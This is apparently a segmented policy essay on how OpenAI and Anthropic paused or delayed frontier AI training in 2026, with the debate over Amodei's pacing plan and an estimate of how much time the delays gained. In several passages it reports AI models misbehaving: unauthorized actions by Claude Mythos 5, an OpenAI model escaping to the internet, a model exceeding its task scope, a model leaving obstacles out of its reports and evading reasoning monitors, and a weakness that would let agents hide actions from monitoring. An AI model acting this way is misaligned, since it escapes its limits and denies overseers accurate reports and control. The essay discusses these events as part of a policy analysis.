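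Anthropic had paused too, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company had deliberately removed the models' normal cyber safeguards for a test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios wrote of the two labs that "neither is stopping".

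The two pauses probably overlapped in August. If so, under the delay formula, only the third lab, which was more than seven months behind, limited how long the two labs could delay the frontier together. The pauses most likely delayed it by a week or two, which is more than either lab could be sure of achieving alone. The delay was shorter than the pauses because each lab stopped only part of its training.

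OpenAI paused a second time after another escape in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

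### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The cancellation cost more than a two-week pause because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model.

OpenAI soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within eight weeks of the start of October and cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this rating as speeding up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable engineering assistant would.

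It is unclear whether the replacement behaved much better. According to the OpenAI safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Without a published comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell how much the eight weeks improved safety.

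OpenAI filled the gap left by its cancellation, so no rival had to. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the press reported the cancellation, but two days is too short to develop a frontier model, so Google would have announced it whatever OpenAI did. This supports premise 2 of the replaceability argument, that a rival would go ahead, though Google was carrying out its own plans rather than exploiting OpenAI's restraint.

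### Amodei's plan and the replies

In January Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and he urged every lab to act as if the attack had been its own failure.

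Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wanted government support for the second, partly because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.

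He also said researchers could use the time to study how failures such as deception and attacks arise, since today's models are capable of both. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

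Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. On 13 September he added that labs could start on common standards without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Alexandr Wang said Meta's lab was putting a growing share of its effort into alignment, which could become the factor that limits scaling, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

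These endorsements commit some speakers to more than others. Altman can slow OpenAI down and has done so. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Musk controls his company, but there is no public sign that it slowed down. Its models trail those of the leading labs, so he stood to gain a lot if those labs slowed down and risked little by saying they should. He also has a reason to want them not to slow down, because Anthropic has a $120.5 billion contract with his company for computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is 'Betting Its Entire Existence On Optimism'*.

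Trump refused. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman responded indirectly by suggesting that a slowdown could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments set up their dialogue on AI later that month, but neither adopted a limit on the pace of AI development.

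### Could the two leading labs simply stop?

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to "Go ahead" and slow down, saying of the frontier, "You are the ones setting it". He argued that if their unreleased models were dangerous enough to justify slowing down, they could do so without new regulation, and that demanding a particular set of rules first would look like "blackmail". If they did not slow down, he would conclude that they had wanted rules to protect their own position.

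Sacks has a good point about OpenAI and Anthropic together. If both stopped, the capability would arrive when the third lab reached it, and in July that lab was more than seven months behind. Google's newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but the two companies could still have gained far more time together than either could alone.

Sacks's argument is weaker against either chief executive individually. Amodei cannot stop Altman, and their labs are usually within a few months of each other. Sacks's invitation also gave the companies no protection from antitrust law if they agreed to hold back products. He proposed something the two could do together, since each says he wants it, but he didn't explain how they could come to rely on each other, which is the whole difficulty in a stag hunt.

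Sacks also suspected self-interested motives. The companies face large product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, he wrote, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, makes the related point that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If they are right, premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because some caution is good business and a leader may lose less by slowing down than the argument assumes.

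### Who watches the labs?

Embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan that a direct rival, OpenAI, promised to copy. The promise was a smaller change than its timing suggests, because METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. In October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

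The review shows that outsiders can find useful information, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will stay independent. Amodei compared them to the officials whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept those officials because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people earning several times as much for similar work, and would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

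Karpf's criticism applies best to evaluators as a lasting system of supervision. In the short run, an evaluator who may want a job at Anthropic can still report that a training run began earlier than the company claimed, and publishing that fact would have an effect even without a fine. But the company could end the arrangement at any time, and Amodei has since asked Congress to require embedded evaluators.

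### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic admitted evaluators in the autumn and also delayed its next frontier model. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining the model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment.

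The company moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that many came from the teams that make models more capable. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Tech Trenches, it is also holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse filters improve.

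As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. While competitors do not have to wait, he is willing to have Anthropic wait less than a quarter as long. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check those decisions.

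### Sales during the slowdown

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* (2026). Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies about $17 billion for the third quarter.

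These sales are weak evidence of what the delay will cost, because a model that begins pretraining in January would not have earned anything in November. The cost will come in 2027, if a rival sells something better while Anthropic's next model is still in training. Tech Trenches points out that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October. That day's price therefore can't show how the market judged the news. The record offering of 19 November is better evidence, because investors bought the shares after the company had listed the delay among its risks.

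Anthropic's contracts will make a longer delay harder. It has committed $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks on average. Anthropic must pay most of this whether or not it is training a new model, although it can use the same chips to serve existing customers. The investor Michael Burry calculates that Anthropic's revenue must grow by 11.6% a month through 2027 to cover its commitments, a rate that would nearly quadruple revenue in a year. In the third quarter revenue grew faster than that, at the equivalent of almost 14% a month, but growth was slowing.

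Burry also called the campaign for a slowdown "self-serving". He argued that slower progress at the frontier would help the established companies stay ahead of Chinese and open-source developers, and that talk of danger advertises the power of the established companies' products. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* notes that this is an allegation, and that Anthropic was warning about catastrophic risks years before it had shares to sell.

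Burry's argument is stronger against the proposed law than against the delay. When Anthropic alone waits six weeks, it gives its challengers time to catch up rather than protecting itself from them. A legal limit on every lab could preserve the current ranking, and auditing and testing rules would cost small labs proportionally more than large ones. Karpf similarly objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

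Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said that a private company could deal more easily with questions of safety and alignment. Burry interpreted that as marketing too. The two chief executives faced the same market at the same time and voiced similar concerns in public, but they made opposite decisions about selling shares. OpenAI had suffered the more serious security failures, however, so part of the difference may reflect the company's position rather than its leader.

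### How much time did the slowdown gain?

Under the delay formula, the gain from Anthropic's six-week delay depends on its lead over the next lab, and the delay alone gains nothing if OpenAI is level or ahead. Nobody outside the labs knows how large that lead is, or whether it exists. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test of legal work more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost, but it chose the tests itself and published no independent ones.

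A model typically held first place on Epoch's index for about seven weeks. If Anthropic's lead is that long, the six-week delay cuts it to one week, and a delay of more than seven weeks would let a rival overtake it. Amodei may have chosen six weeks with this in mind, or the security work may have needed that long. He called six weeks substantial, given how close the leading American labs are to one another.

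In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calculates how much time the 14-day wait would add. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car.

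The delay reaches 84 days only if rivals don't catch up. Suppose Anthropic starts 49 days ahead and its rivals never wait. After three generations, its 14-day waits have reduced its lead to seven days. A rival overtakes it during the fourth wait, so the policy delays the frontier by only 49 days. If half of the rivals' progress depends on Anthropic's, each wait shortens the lead by only seven days. Anthropic then stays ahead through all six waits, and the frontier arrives the full 84 days later.

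Amodei's target was an extra year or two. On Häggström's assumptions, his unilateral steps would add 84 days, less than a quarter of the lower figure. His proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation, or 360 to 540 days over six generations. That could come close to his target if no foreign lab overtook the American ones in the meantime.

Häggström thinks the proper response is to stop without waiting for anyone, because someone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance of delaying it. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote replies defending it.

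When labs are close together, nearly all the benefit of SURA must come from raising awareness, because stopping alone gains so little time. It is hard to predict how much attention a stop would attract. Trump ignored an essay, but a leading company that gave up tens of billions of dollars in revenue would give governments much stronger evidence that it believed its own warnings. The company would also lose its seat at later negotiations, and its engineers and chips could go to labs that had not stopped.

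### Judgment or circumstances?

Security failures explain most of what the labs did between July and October. OpenAI and Anthropic have very different leaders, yet after similar incidents both paused training and moved effort to security. A replacement for either leader would probably have done much the same, since a lab that cannot contain its models risks further attacks and lawsuits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue.

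OpenAI had more discretion when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have released the model to selected customers, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, or released it with added restrictions that might not have worked. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so a chief executive who cared only about sales might have withheld it too.

Staff pressure probably mattered more at Anthropic. Almost one in ten of its employees had signed the July letter, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei had signed the letter himself and needed little persuading, but the staff may have made it safe for him to act, since he could expect few of them to leave over a six-week delay.

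Anthropic's November delay depended most on its leader's discretion. By his account, no incident forced it, and the company had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier, so a chief executive could have started pretraining on time without breaking a public commitment. But the delay also helped protect Anthropic's expensive model weights from theft by a competitor or a foreign government. Even a purely commercial leader might have accepted some delay to fix 18,000 security issues, though perhaps not six weeks or the transfer of 100 people from the teams that improve models.

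Competition is also only one of the three reasons Amodei gives for not stopping altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, his own beliefs keep Anthropic building, and a successor with different beliefs might choose otherwise under the same competitive pressure.
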